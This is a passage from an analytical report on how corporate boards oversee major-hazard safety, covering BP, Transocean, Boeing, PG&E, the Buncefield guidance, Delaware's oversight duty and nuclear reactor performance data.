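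The board also set up a Gulf of Mexico committee, which oversaw the response to the spill from 2010 until 2016. Ian Davis, a former head of the consulting firm McKinsey, chaired it. A temporary committee like this can keep lawsuits and clean-up costs from taking over SEEAC's agenda.

### Monitors who also reported to the government

BP had chosen to appoint Wilson, though under pressure from the panel and public opinion. It had less choice about outside monitoring after Deepwater Horizon. A BP subsidiary pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and in January 2013 a federal court put it on probation on terms that included outside monitors. In March 2014 BP made a separate five-year agreement with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had suspended it from new federal contracts. The agreement covered Texas City and BP's oil leaks in Alaska as well as Deepwater Horizon.

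BP (2016) describes how these arrangements worked in 2015. The table compares them with Wilson's appointment.

| Monitor | Basis | Area covered | Sent reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent monitor (Wilson) | Board appointment, 2007 | Five US refineries | Chair of SEEAC |
| Process safety monitor | Guilty plea | Deepwater drilling in the Gulf | BP and the Justice Department |
| Ethics monitor | Guilty plea and EPA agreement | Gulf business, then BP's other US businesses | BP, the Justice Department and the EPA |
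| EPA independent auditor | EPA agreement | Compliance with the agreement | BP, the EPA and the other monitors |

The later monitors were harder to ignore than Wilson, who could have complained to the directors or resigned if BP had disregarded him. Prosecutors would find out if BP disregarded the process safety monitor, and the company risked breaking the terms of its probation. The EPA could threaten BP's federal contracts.

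Staff may be less candid with a monitor who has this kind of legal backing, because they know prosecutors will read the report. Lawyers will also want to check every answer. Nobody has compared monitors with and without legal backing closely enough to say which find more problems.

The ethics monitor also made recommendations about the board. By 2015 BP's chief ethics officer was meeting SEEAC, the audit committee or both every quarter, and could contact either committee's chair directly. The officer briefed them on trends in staff concerns and internal investigations, which directors might otherwise have seen only as isolated cases. Until April 2016 the officer reported to BP's general counsel, whose job includes limiting the company's legal liability.

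Neither the ethics monitor nor the process safety monitor identified any violation of the probation terms in 2015. This suggests that BP complied, but it's only indirect evidence about safety, because a company can do everything it promised and still have a dangerous well if the promises left something out.

### Counting serious events

Yearly counts of serious leaks and fires are a more direct test of the second round of reforms. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main standards body, published a common standard for these counts in April 2010, the month of the accident. The standard arose from one of the CSB's recommendations after Texas City. It sorts indicators into four tiers, with the most serious events in Tier 1. Companies can publish Tiers 1 and 2 to compare themselves with others, and use Tiers 3 and 4 inside each plant.

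BP's annual count of Tier 1 events fell from more than 70 in 2011 to about 20 in 2013, a drop far too large to be due to chance. The count then stayed between roughly 15 and 30 for the rest of the decade.

Some of the fall in leaks came from selling assets. When a company sells a plant, that plant's leaks disappear from the company's figures even if the new owner has just as many. BP sold the Texas City and Carson refineries in 2013, but a large part of the fall came in 2012. BP was already selling oilfields by then to pay for the spill, so it is hard to say how much safer its remaining sites had become. A separate count for the sites BP owned throughout the period would show this much better than the company's total.

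The definition has changed too. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* notes that the 2021 edition of the standard adopted new criteria for which releases count and required companies to weight events by severity. Counts from before and after the change are therefore not strictly comparable.

BP also began to track overdue inspections, leaks and releases of flammable gas in response to another CSB recommendation, on indicators for senior executives. The agency closed that recommendation as satisfied in January 2013, but in 2016 it found that very similar measures had revealed little about the safeguards at Macondo. The measures suit a refinery, where most of the danger comes from liquids and gases escaping from pipes and vessels. On a drilling rig, they don't show the early signs of a blowout, which begins inside the well.

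### Paying executives for safety

Dudley made safety the only criterion for employees' bonuses in the last quarter of 2010. That was a strong signal, but BP could hardly base bonuses on safety alone for long. In later years safety was one measure among several, and in 2017, for example, it determined about a fifth of executive directors' annual bonuses.

Event counts are an unreliable basis for bonuses, even when everyone reports honestly. If BP's underlying rate were 20 Tier 1 events a year, chance alone would produce 15 or fewer in about one year in six. Executives would then appear to have cut serious accidents by at least a quarter, even though the underlying rate had not changed. The Baker Panel preferred targets for closing known gaps by set dates, which depend less on luck, though managers might choose easy deadlines.

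Overlapping committee membership gave BP's directors a way to deal with this. By March 2018 Ann Dowling, who chaired the remuneration committee, also sat on SEEAC, and Boeckmann, SEEAC's chair, sat on the remuneration committee. At least two people deciding bonuses had therefore seen the safety reports and could object if a good score did not match them.

Transocean had a worse arrangement, in which the executive compensation committee set the bonus targets rather than the health, safety and environment committee. In the 2009 scheme, safety counted for 20% of the bonus, financial results for 70% and building new rigs for 10%. All three safety measures dealt mainly with injuries and dropped objects. In September 2009, Transocean's president, Steven Newman, wrote to senior managers that the company's leading indicators were just different ways of counting incidents and had nothing to do with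 preventing them.

He suggested asking rig managers how many tasks had gone ahead without a planning discussion. He predicted that they would answer zero, and he could then ask how they knew. It's a good question for directors too, because it tests whether a manager has checked the figure or only passed it on.

After the deaths on *Deepwater Horizon*, Transocean's formula still produced a 2010 safety score of 115% of target. The compensation committee used its discretion to reduce the payout to 67%, and the company told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety. After a public outcry, executives gave their safety bonuses to the families of the dead. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reports that the health, safety and environment committee met once in 2010, while the audit committee met 17 times. By 2014, Transocean had raised the weight of safety to 30% and based the safety score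 on process safety events.

### The Toledo fire

On 20 September 2022 a fire at BP's refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two brothers who worked there, Ben and Max Morrissey. Toledo was one of the five refineries that Wilson had monitored.

During an upset in the plant, naphtha, a flammable liquid similar to petrol, overflowed into a drum meant for fuel gas. The brothers opened valves to drain it, and naphtha spilled onto the ground. The vapour spread and ignited. In its 2024 report, the CSB found that the control room had received more than 3,700 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire, far too many for operators to work out which ones mattered.

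Overfilling and poorly managed alarms were both familiar problems from Texas City. In its Toledo report, the CSB described Texas City as so well known that everyone in the chemical industry should have learned about it, and advised companies to build systems that spread the lessons of past accidents, using vessel overflow as its example.

One accident can't show whether BP's reforms reduced the overall risk, but this one repeated an old failure. BP's directors had known since 2005 that an overfilled vessel could kill people. They could have asked for a list of every refinery vessel that might overflow, with the automatic safeguard on each, and asked again every year about those that relied on an operator noticing an alarm.

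In August 2022, the month before the fire, BP agreed to sell its half of the refinery to its partner, Cenovus. The sale closed in February 2023, so Toledo no longer adds to BP's event counts.

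## 2009 to 2026: Board safety duties in other industries and in law

On 11 December 2005, nine months after an overfilled vessel led to the Texas City explosion, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot north of London. Its gauge had stuck, and the separate switch that should have stopped the flow did not work. The vapour exploded early on a Sunday morning, when few people were nearby. The blast injured 43 people and killed nobody, but the OECD put the total cost at more than €1.25 billion.

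### What the guidance asks of directors

British regulators, companies and unions worked together on the lessons of Buncefield in the Process Safety Leadership Group. *PSLG Principles of Process Safety Leadership* (2009) contains eight principles and nine arrangements for putting them into practice. The OECD's 2012 guidance covers similar topics and ends with 39 questions for senior leaders. Leaders are supposed to answer the questions themselves before passing them to a safety manager, and to answer "yes" only if they can easily demonstrate it.

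| Subject | British principles, 2009 | OECD guidance, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Define and champion process safety at board level; hold directors to account for it | Name a responsible director; discuss process safety at every board meeting |
| Expertise | At least one director fully conversant with process safety, to advise on the effects of board decisions | Train senior leaders; keep them in post long enough to see the results of their decisions |
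| Risk and money | Review risks regularly; provide appropriate resources | Understand the main hazards and safeguards; budget for each site's age, condition and hazards |
| Information | Review leading and lagging indicators routinely | Have the purpose of each indicator explained; audit whether procedures control the risk |
| Workers | Involve them in designing safeguards and reviewing performance | Remove barriers to bad news, for example with a direct route from the shop floor |
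| Follow-up | Keep records of design, changes and past incidents | Be accountable for completing actions from major audits and investigations |
| Pay and objectives | No specific advice | Put process safety in leaders' own performance agreements |
| Openness | Publish performance in annual reports; share lessons with other companies | Much the same |

The OECD's question about time in post matters because a manager who puts off maintenance may have moved to another job by the time the equipment fails, leaving the successor to take the blame.

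The British requirement for a knowledgeable director resembles what the CSB asked of BP in 2007, but it has a large exception. If a company's board is outside Britain, responsibility for leadership passes to its most senior managers in Britain, who may know the site well but have little say over its budget.

Neither document specifies how often directors should see the indicators. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's voluntary guidance for offshore companies recommends monthly safety briefings for the board, quarterly reviews and immediate notice of process safety incidents.

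### How far companies comply

The British principles were voluntary at first, but regulators later gave them some force. In a guide for their inspectors, the agencies that jointly enforce the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations said inspectors should use their legal powers when poor leadership lies behind poor control of risk, and should look for failures at board level after a major accident (COMAH Competent Authority, 2019).

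The COMAH Strategic Forum's *Process Safety Leadership* (2023) describes the first 19 of these leadership inspections. Its rating percentages match a total of 14 sites. One site gave inspectors "strong assurance" about its leadership, four gave good assurance, five some, three limited and one poor. The lowest-rated company received three improvement notices (legal orders to fix a problem), one of which concerned training for people who manage major hazards.

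These ratings can't show how common good leadership is across the industry. Inspectors chose sites partly because they already had concerns about them, which would make the results look worse than average. Operators also received the questions in advance, which would make the results look better. Coverage also varied by topic, with inspectors examining board involvement and competence at 16 of the 19 sites but the publication of safety performance at only seven.

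The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) ran a similar programme offshore after becoming concerned in 2018 that safety had stopped improving. HSE (2025) reported that the 13 North Sea operators it had inspected were cooperating more than before, but that the industry had become more willing to tolerate deteriorating safeguards instead of repairing them and had lost skills through job cuts. Inspectors did not score the operators, according to SAFTENG's *Process Safety Leadership Assessment (UK’s HSE Energy Division)*, so nobody can use the programme to rank companies or measure later progress.

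In *Two Decades After Buncefield, Leadership Remains the True Safety System*, Gus Carroll, who chairs the COMAH Strategic Forum, drew on more than 30 HSE interventions and an industry survey of over 90 oil and gas operators. He wrote that senior leaders knew their responsibilities and had indicators to look at, but that companies rarely trained them systematically. He also thought companies relied too much on the regulator's inspections and too little on their own audits. All the original signatories signed the principles again in 2025. That November, HSE (2025) said it would rely on offshore companies' own annual action plans and inspect their leadership only where it had concerns.

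Compliance matters only if the principles reduce accidents, and there is little evidence that they do. *Exploring the Relationships Between Corporate Governance and Safety* (2023), an HSE study for Britain's nuclear regulator, found very little earlier work on the question. The researchers reviewed ten major failures, including the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and found boards and senior leaders who dismissed bad news or tolerated retaliation against people who brought it. They concluded that poor governance probably contributes to many accidents, but that nobody has yet shown that good governance leads to good safety. Their own study could not show this because it had no accident-free companies for comparison. They also suspected that many companies without accidents have the same faults, which go unnoticed because nobody investigates them.

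### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Directors who ignore this guidance face no automatic penalty. In the United States, directors' main personal legal risk is a shareholder lawsuit, often under the law of Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are incorporated.

Delaware courts have recognised a duty of oversight since a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings important information to the board, and must then pay attention to it. They can be liable if they made no real effort to set up a system for reporting a central risk, or if they had a system and knowingly ignored a serious warning.

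In both situations, directors are liable only if they acted in bad faith, which here means roughly that they knew they were failing to do their job. A director who tried but did the job badly is not liable under this duty. Shearman's *Mission Critical Board Oversight* (2021) reports that the judge in the Boeing case described such claims as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" for a plaintiff.

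The procedure is also demanding. The claim belongs to the company, so shareholders must first persuade the court that the board can't be trusted to decide whether to sue. They usually do this by alleging specific facts showing that at least half of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. The court takes the alleged facts as true at this stage, so a ruling for the shareholders lets the case continue without deciding whether the directors broke the law.

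#### Blue Bell's ice cream

In early 2015, products from Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest American ice cream makers, caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection. Three people died. The company recalled all its products, temporarily closed all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce. A shareholder sued the directors. The trial court dismissed the case because the board had received reports on the company's operations from managers and outsiders.

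The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) reversed that decision. As JD Supra explains, the court accepted that the company had some food safety programmes and nominally complied with federal rules. But according to the complaint, the board had no committee or process of its own for food safety. Managers had no standing instruction to report on the subject, according to Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. VanHofwegen, in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, notes that management received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, and that the shareholder found no mention of them in that year's board minutes.

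Blue Bell sold only ice cream, so food safety was central to its business. The court could infer bad faith because directors with no way of hearing about contamination could hardly claim to have tried to oversee food safety.

#### Boeing's board before the crashes

A crash is an obvious danger for a company that builds airliners, even if, like Boeing, it also makes many other products. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

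Morgan Zurn, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, let the shareholders' main claim against the directors go ahead. Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, relied on these alleged facts about the board before the crashes:

- none of its five standing committees had the task of overseeing aircraft safety, and none of their charters mentioned it;
- the audit committee dealt with risk in general, but never discussed safety in connection with the 737 MAX between the aircraft's development and its grounding;
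- a former director who retired in 2011 had said that the board had no tools to oversee safety.

Boeing's board had reasons to examine safety more closely. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety, grounded Boeing's 787 in 2013 after battery fires. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay the FAA $12 million, and up to $24 million more if it failed to improve its compliance.

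Zurn found that the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of oversight failure. The claim of the first kind rested on the lack of any reporting system. The claim of the second kind rested on the months between the crashes, when the directors allegedly treated the first crash mainly as a problem for Boeing's reputation. They held their first call about it more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional.

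Two months after the ruling, Boeing's directors settled the case for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith. Boeing also agreed to appoint another director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to create an ombudsman for employees who do regulatory work for the FAA.

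#### What the standard leaves untouched

These rulings give boards a strong reason to create a safety committee and a regular report, but much less reason to find out whether the report is any good. Had Delaware's test applied to BP, a British company, its directors would probably have escaped liability for Texas City because they had a committee that received an annual report covering process safety. The gaps in that report would have looked like poor oversight, which is not enough for liability.

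Lawyers' advice to boards also tends to focus on records. *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks*, published by the CLS Blue Sky Blog in 2021, stresses that boards should document their oversight in a form they can give to shareholders who demand company records. Good minutes can show whether managers kept their promises, but a board can also fill its minutes with safety presentations that nobody challenged.

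The duty protects the company and its shareholders. Zurn described the dead and their families as the primary victims of the crashes, but any damages in this kind of case go to the company. Shareholders would have little reason to sue over an accident that harmed many outsiders but cost the company little. The same duty applies to directors of AI developers incorporated in Delaware.

### Boeing's Aerospace Safety Committee

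Boeing's directors created an Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019, five months after the second 737 MAX crash. It oversaw the safety of the design, manufacture, operation and maintenance of the company's products. Boeing also set up a central product safety organisation and had its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of business managers.

The first chair was Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral who had been a director throughout the 737 MAX's development and was among those the shareholders sued. The committee later gained members less connected to the plane's development, including David Joyce, who had run General Electric's jet engine business, and John Richardson, the admiral who has also led Constellation's nuclear committee.

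#### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new 737 MAX about six minutes after Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 took off from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an emergency exit. Nobody was in the seat next to the hole, and the crew landed safely with only minor injuries on board.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents, found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug in September 2023 so that others could repair damaged rivets beside it. They didn't record this, so nobody knew to check that the bolts had been put back. In 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing for not giving factory workers adequate training, guidance and supervision. It also found that the process for recording removed parts had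 been a problem for years, and that the FAA had not dealt with it effectively.

The door plug came off more than four years after Boeing's board created the committee. Two of the explanations for BP's failures don't fit this case. The committee's remit covered manufacturing, so directors had not limited their reforms to the part of the business that caused the last disaster. Some members also understood aircraft and other dangerous technology.

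A lack of information is a more likely explanation, although the public record doesn't show what the committee had heard about missing paperwork. A count of recorded removals would not have helped, because the dangerous removals went unrecorded. Auditors could have found some of them by inspecting a sample of airplanes for signs of work and checking those signs against the records. A director could have asked for the result of that audit without knowing anything about door plugs.

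Boeing was also late to change its incentives. In March 2024, it announced that safety and quality would determine 60% of the annual bonus score for executives in its commercial airplane business, where financial results had previously counted for most of the score. In May, it gave the FAA a recovery plan with six indicators, including hours of rework and the number of jobs left unfinished when an airplane moved down the production line. These are leading indicators, because unfinished jobs give workers more reasons to reopen parts of an airplane that others have already closed. Boeing may have tracked some of them before, but their place in the recovery plan suggests that the committee had not been watching them closely.

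#### What the expert panel found

The FAA had convened a panel of outside experts in 2023 under a law that Congress passed after the crashes. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents and interviewed over 250 people. Its February 2024 report made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

The panel described a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company on safety culture. Many employees did not understand how the company's safety procedures applied to them, or which of several reporting systems to use. Some Boeing engineers check designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had reorganised their management to protect them from pressure, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate against them, for example through decisions about pay.

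The panel did most of its work before the door plug came off, so this evidence is independent of the accident. It suggests that the reforms changed Boeing's organisation chart and policies well before they changed work in the factory. A safety committee that mostly hears from senior managers would get the more optimistic view. It could test that view by meeting inspectors and mechanics without their managers, or by comparing survey answers from staff at different levels.

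#### Boeing's position in 2026

After the accident the FAA limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, and at the start of 2026 Boeing still needed the agency's permission to build more. In December 2025 Boeing bought back most of its supplier Spirit AeroSystems, so Boeing's directors are now also responsible for the factory that made the fuselage with the damaged rivets.

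Prosecutors imposed less outside oversight on Boeing than once seemed likely. In 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty to fraud over the 737 MAX and accept an independent monitor, but a judge rejected the deal. A new agreement in 2025 let Boeing avoid prosecution and required it to hire a compliance consultant instead of a monitor. The committee must therefore rely more on the FAA and Boeing's own auditors for evidence that does not come from management.

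One accident is only weak evidence against the committee. But in more than four years, the committee either did not find a known weakness in record-keeping at the factory that builds the company's best-selling airplane, or did not get it fixed.

### Pacific Gas and Electric

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, has several dangerous businesses under one board, so they can be compared. It runs the two-reactor Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, more than 6,000 miles of high-pressure gas pipeline and over 18,000 miles of power transmission lines.

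On 9 September 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco. The fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. The pipe had had a defective weld since it was installed in 1956, but PG&E's records described it as seamless, so the company had no reason to look for one. Workers took 95 minutes to shut off the gas. In 2016 a jury convicted PG&E of violating pipeline safety law and obstructing the investigation.

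In the years after the explosion, PG&E's board had a Nuclear, Operations, and Safety Committee, later renamed the Safety and Nuclear Oversight Committee. Its members included Richard Meserve, a former chairman of the NRC. The committee covered the reactors as well as gas and electricity, so the wildfires that followed are a fair test of a combined committee.

On 8 November 2018 a worn metal hook broke on a PG&E transmission line that was almost a century old. The live wire it held came loose and started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. The company was already on probation for San Bruno, with a monitor checking its safety work. William Alsup, the judge who supervised its probation from 2017 to 2022, said PG&E had started at least 31 wildfires in those five years, killing 113 people.

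#### Why the nuclear record looks better

Diablo Canyon has had failures but no serious accident. In 2009, staff discovered that an earlier repair had stopped important emergency cooling valves at Unit 2 from opening properly, and that the reactor had run that way for about 18 months.

Some of the difference from gas and electricity may be luck. Diablo Canyon's two reactors have run for about 80 reactor-years in total. If each had a 1 in 400 chance of a meltdown every year, the plant would still have had an 82% chance of reaching 2026 without one ($e^{-80/400} \approx 0.82$). That level of risk would be terrible by American standards, since the country's reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without a meltdown since 1979. The plant's clean record is therefore only weak evidence that the committee oversaw it well.

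The other differences lie mostly outside the boardroom. The NRC keeps inspectors permanently at Diablo Canyon, and INPO evaluates the plant. A committee of three experts appointed by California officials also reviews the plant's safety and holds public meetings. No comparable group of outsiders watched the power lines before the fires. Equipment spread over thousands of miles of forest is also much harder to inspect than two reactors on one site.

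PG&E's directors could thus compare management's account of Diablo Canyon with several others. But they depended on the company's own inspections and records to know the condition of a hook on a remote transmission tower, and its records at San Bruno had been wrong. The committee probably did not cause this difference, since the same directors oversaw both businesses, but it does not seem to have corrected it. After San Bruno, its members had good reason to ask which other old equipment had missing or doubtful records, starting with lines that ran through dry forest near towns.

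The committee's remit may also have been too broad. A former nuclear regulator's knowledge is most useful for reactors, which already had the most expert scrutiny. A separate committee for gas and electricity would have had more time for the power lines, but it would have needed its own source of information to do much better.

California went further than Delaware after the Camp Fire. Under a 2019 state law, an electric utility that wants an annual safety certificate must have a board safety committee whose members have relevant safety experience. Utilities have a strong financial reason to comply, because the certificate makes it easier to recover wildfire costs from customers. The law also requires boards to report to the state regulator on safety, and utilities to give weight to safety when they set executive pay.

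## 1980 to 2026: What the outcome data show

California's legislators pressed utilities to form board safety committees because they expected the committees to prevent fires. The American nuclear industry is a good place to check whether such expectations are justified. For decades, the same regulator has collected reactor owners' reports of failures much smaller than a meltdown, so researchers have data to study without waiting for disasters. The reports leave little doubt that reactors now break down much less often than they did in 1979. It is harder to establish why, and harder still to show that boards contributed.

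### How reactor performance changed

A scram is a rapid shutdown in which control rods enter the core and stop the chain reaction. An unplanned scram usually means that equipment has failed or an operator has made a mistake. It also strains the plant and relies on safety systems that may fail. Unplanned scrams are therefore useful warning signs, and they used to be common.

| Years | What the figure counts | Average per reactor per year |
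|---|---|---|
| 1976–79 | Unplanned outages that began with a scram, 47 older reactors | 5.4 |
| 1980–85 | Same | 3.7 |
| 1986–91 | Same | 1.8 |
| 1999 | Automatic scrams, all reactors | 0.64 |
| 2008 | Same | 0.29 |
| 2011–25 | Automatic and manual scrams, all reactors | About 0.5 |

The first three averages are based on outage counts in *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996). The next two come from the NRC's *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results*, and the last is based on *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a log on the unofficial trade site NukeWorker. The 1999 rate was about an eighth of the late-1970s rate, but the two rates cover different groups of reactors and use different definitions.

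The improvement then levelled off. In the NRC's *Fiscal Year 2015 Results of the Industry Trends Program* (2016), the rate of unplanned scrams was 0.48 per 7,000 hours of operation in 2006 and 0.54 in 2015, with no significant trend over the period. Five other indicators improved significantly over those years. Two concerned the reactor's cooling water, and the other three concerned emergency drills and public warning systems, which can limit the harm from an accident but don't make one less likely.

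The NRC also counts "significant events", which its staff identify by screening reports for problems such as the failure of important safety equipment. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022), the average number of these events has been almost zero for more than 25 years. This is reassuring, but with so few events, it is hard to tell whether a later reform helped.

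Workers' radiation doses also fell, to about one-sixth of their 1985 level, according to the NRC, as quoted in *Statement for the Record* (Fertel, 2009). Fertel ran the industry's lobby group, but the figure came from the regulator. In 2008 the average monitored worker received about 0.1 rem, roughly a third of what an average American gets from natural sources in a year.

Capacity factor is the electricity a reactor generates as a share of what it would generate at full power all year. The American average was below 60% around 1980 and above 90% in 2008, and it has stayed near that level since. Capacity factor mainly measures productivity. If an operator puts off repairs, a reactor can still have an excellent capacity factor until something breaks.

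In its latest annual assessments, for 2025, the NRC placed five of 95 reactors in the second of its five performance categories (Davies, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*, 2026). The year before, it placed nine of 94 there (Nuclear News, *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors*, 2026). Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 40% of the time. One of the five reactors in the 2025 group was Watts Bar Unit 2, where TVA had failed to maintain the public address system.

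### What good figures missed

Unit 1 at Three Mile Island was the twin of Unit 2, the reactor that melted down. Before the accident, Unit 1 had the lowest risk of unplanned outages of the 47 reactors that David and colleagues studied, a quarter of the average. Yet it had the same valve flaw that played a major part in the accident. A director who judged Unit 1 by its outages would have thought it among the safest reactors in the country.

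Industry-wide averages hid a serious danger at Davis-Besse, as BP's merged figures did at one of its sites. In June 2001, the NRC's *Development of an Industry Trends Program for Operating Power Reactors* reported no significant adverse trends. Nine months later, workers found the cavity in the plant's reactor head.

The NRC's staff wrote that a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 scrams per plant per year might be statistically significant without adding much to the overall risk, and that the risk might even have fallen if more dangerous failures had become rarer. Likewise, a company that reduces its scrams has probably improved its maintenance, but it may have done nothing about the failure most likely to melt the core.

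### Why so many explanations fit

Almost everything that could have made reactors safer changed within a few years of the accident. The NRC stationed more inspectors at plants and demanded more detailed reports. INPO began its evaluations, and by 1985 it had more than 400 employees and an annual budget of $44 million. Utilities had 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 and 71 in 1988, and their training staff grew eightfold over the decade. Operators also gained experience with reactors that had been fairly new in 1979.

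In 1988 the NRC began requiring plants to carry out probabilistic risk assessments, in which engineers estimate how likely each kind of failure is and what would follow from it. According to a study described in the UCLA Anderson Review, these assessments improved safety, and the effect in other industries should be at least as large. From the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and a few large companies bought up reactors. Some utilities also formed nuclear oversight committees during this period.

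People can credit the same improvement to different causes. Fertel called the steady improvement in performance "proof" of INPO's influence. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treated the 1979 accident as a natural experiment in tighter regulation. But INPO opened in the same year that regulation tightened, so simply comparing performance before and after 1979 cannot separate their effects. The NRC wrote in 2001 that both the industry's efforts and its own oversight could have been responsible.

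### Outages after Three Mile Island

David and colleagues made the most careful comparison of performance before and after the accident. They used 5,349 periods of operation at 47 reactors between 1976 and 1991. These included every American reactor above 200 megawatts operating commercially before 1976, so each had several years of data from before the accident.

Simple outage rates can mislead. A reactor that spends half the year shut for repairs has less time in which to break down. The risk also changes during a run: it is high in the first days after a restart, falls, and rises again if the run is very long. The researchers therefore estimated the hazard, which is the chance that a running reactor will have an unplanned outage at a given moment. Their model has the form

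$$h(t) = h_0(t)\, e^{a + bx}$$

Here $h_0(t)$ describes how the risk changes with time $t$ since the restart. The term $a$ raises or lowers the risk for a particular reactor in a particular period, and $bx$ adjusts for circumstances such as time since refuelling and the length of the previous outage. If $a$ falls by 0.69, the reactor's risk halves at every point in its run.

Compared with 1976–79, average risk was 20% lower in 1980–85 and 49% lower in 1986–91. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure is 44% to 54%, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Risk fell significantly at 27 of the 47 reactors and rose significantly at none.

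The timing is some evidence that experience was not the main cause. Operators usually learn fastest when a plant is new, but these reactors improved faster in their second decade than in their first. Reforms that took years to complete, such as building simulators and retraining operators, fit that pattern better.

David and colleagues also pointed out that the worst reactors improved most, as one would expect if regulators and INPO had concentrated on them. Of the 15 reactors with the highest initial risk, 12 improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest. This argument is weaker. Luck cannot explain why the average for all 47 reactors halved, but some reactors with very bad figures in 1976–79 had probably been unlucky and would have improved without any reform. The researchers replied that the best reactors' figures should then have got worse as their good luck ended,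 and they generally hadn't. But if risk was falling everywhere, that could have offset the end of their luck.

The study includes no reactors that were not subject to the reforms. Its results therefore support the view that the reforms worked as a package, but they cannot be used to separate the NRC's effect from INPO's, let alone isolate what directors contributed.

The operating company seems to affect a reactor's outage risk. In the late 1970s, Brunswick 2 in North Carolina had four times the outage risk of Cooper Station in Nebraska, although the two reactors were of similar size and age and came from the same manufacturer. Reactors that shared a site and an operator usually performed alike, with no significant difference in ten of 11 such groups. The quality of management is an obvious explanation, but reactors on one site often also share engineers, builders and the design of everything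 outside the reactor itself.

### A misleading test of directors' committees

Readers can compare the study's results for individual reactors with what is known about their owners' boards. In the table, 1.0 is the average risk of an unplanned outage for all the reactors in 1976–79.

| Reactor | Directors' nuclear committee in 1986–91 | Risk in 1976–79 | Risk in 1986–91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island 1 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.37 |
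| Oyster Creek | Yes | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Peach Bottom 2 | For part of the period | 1.11 | 0.96 |
| Peach Bottom 3 | For part of the period | 1.27 | 0.95 |
| Millstone 1 | Apparently not | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| Millstone 2 | Apparently not | 1.33 | 0.60 |

Taken at face value, these figures suggest that committees do harm. Estimated risk rose at only three reactors in the study, and two of them, Three Mile Island 1 and Oyster Creek, belonged to GPU. At Millstone, where the trustees apparently had no committee, estimated risk fell by more than half.

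That conclusion would be wrong because the increases at GPU's reactors were small enough to be due to chance, and both reactors had started with unusually low risk. GPU had also formed its committee because of an accident and a long dispute with the NRC, so its reactors were unlikely to resemble those of a utility without such problems.

The Millstone figures show the limits of using outages as a measure. They end in 1991, five years before all three of the plant's reactors were shut. Outages had become much rarer even though managers did not tolerate dissent, a problem that a committee watching only outages would have missed.

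### Plants that changed owners

Reactor sales after the late 1990s allowed a better comparison, because only about half of the reactors changed hands. These went from utilities that had state regulators set their prices to companies that sold electricity at market prices, while the rest stayed with regulated utilities. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make money.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after the sales. The study covers 103 reactors and compares changes at those that left regulated ownership with changes over the same years at those that did not. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all reactors equally, such as a new NRC rule. Hausman (2013), *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, describes the method more fully, but its figures may differ slightly from the published ones.

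| Outcome | Estimated change after the sale | Change for the same amount of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the NRC | −35% | −42% |

The middle column gives the total effect. None of those estimates is significant at the usual 5% level, although the data rule out an increase of more than about 6% in shutdowns and power changes. The last column adjusts for reactors running more after the sale, which gave them more time to fail. In that column, the estimate for shutdowns and power changes is significant at the 1% level, and the estimate for enforcement actions is significant at the 5% level. Workers' radiation exposure also fell, but the estimates are imprecise.

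The effects were modest in absolute terms. The average reactor had 0.86 unplanned shutdowns or power changes a year, so a 17% reduction means about one fewer every seven years.

If owners had sold reactors because they were unsafe, safety might have improved later even without the sales. But changes in state law largely determined which reactors left regulated ownership. Hausman also compared the reactors that were later sold with those that were not, using data from 1996–98, before any of the sales, and found no significant difference in their safety figures. The main exception was that enforcement actions had been rising at the reactors that were later sold, so some of the later fall in those actions could have been a return to normal.

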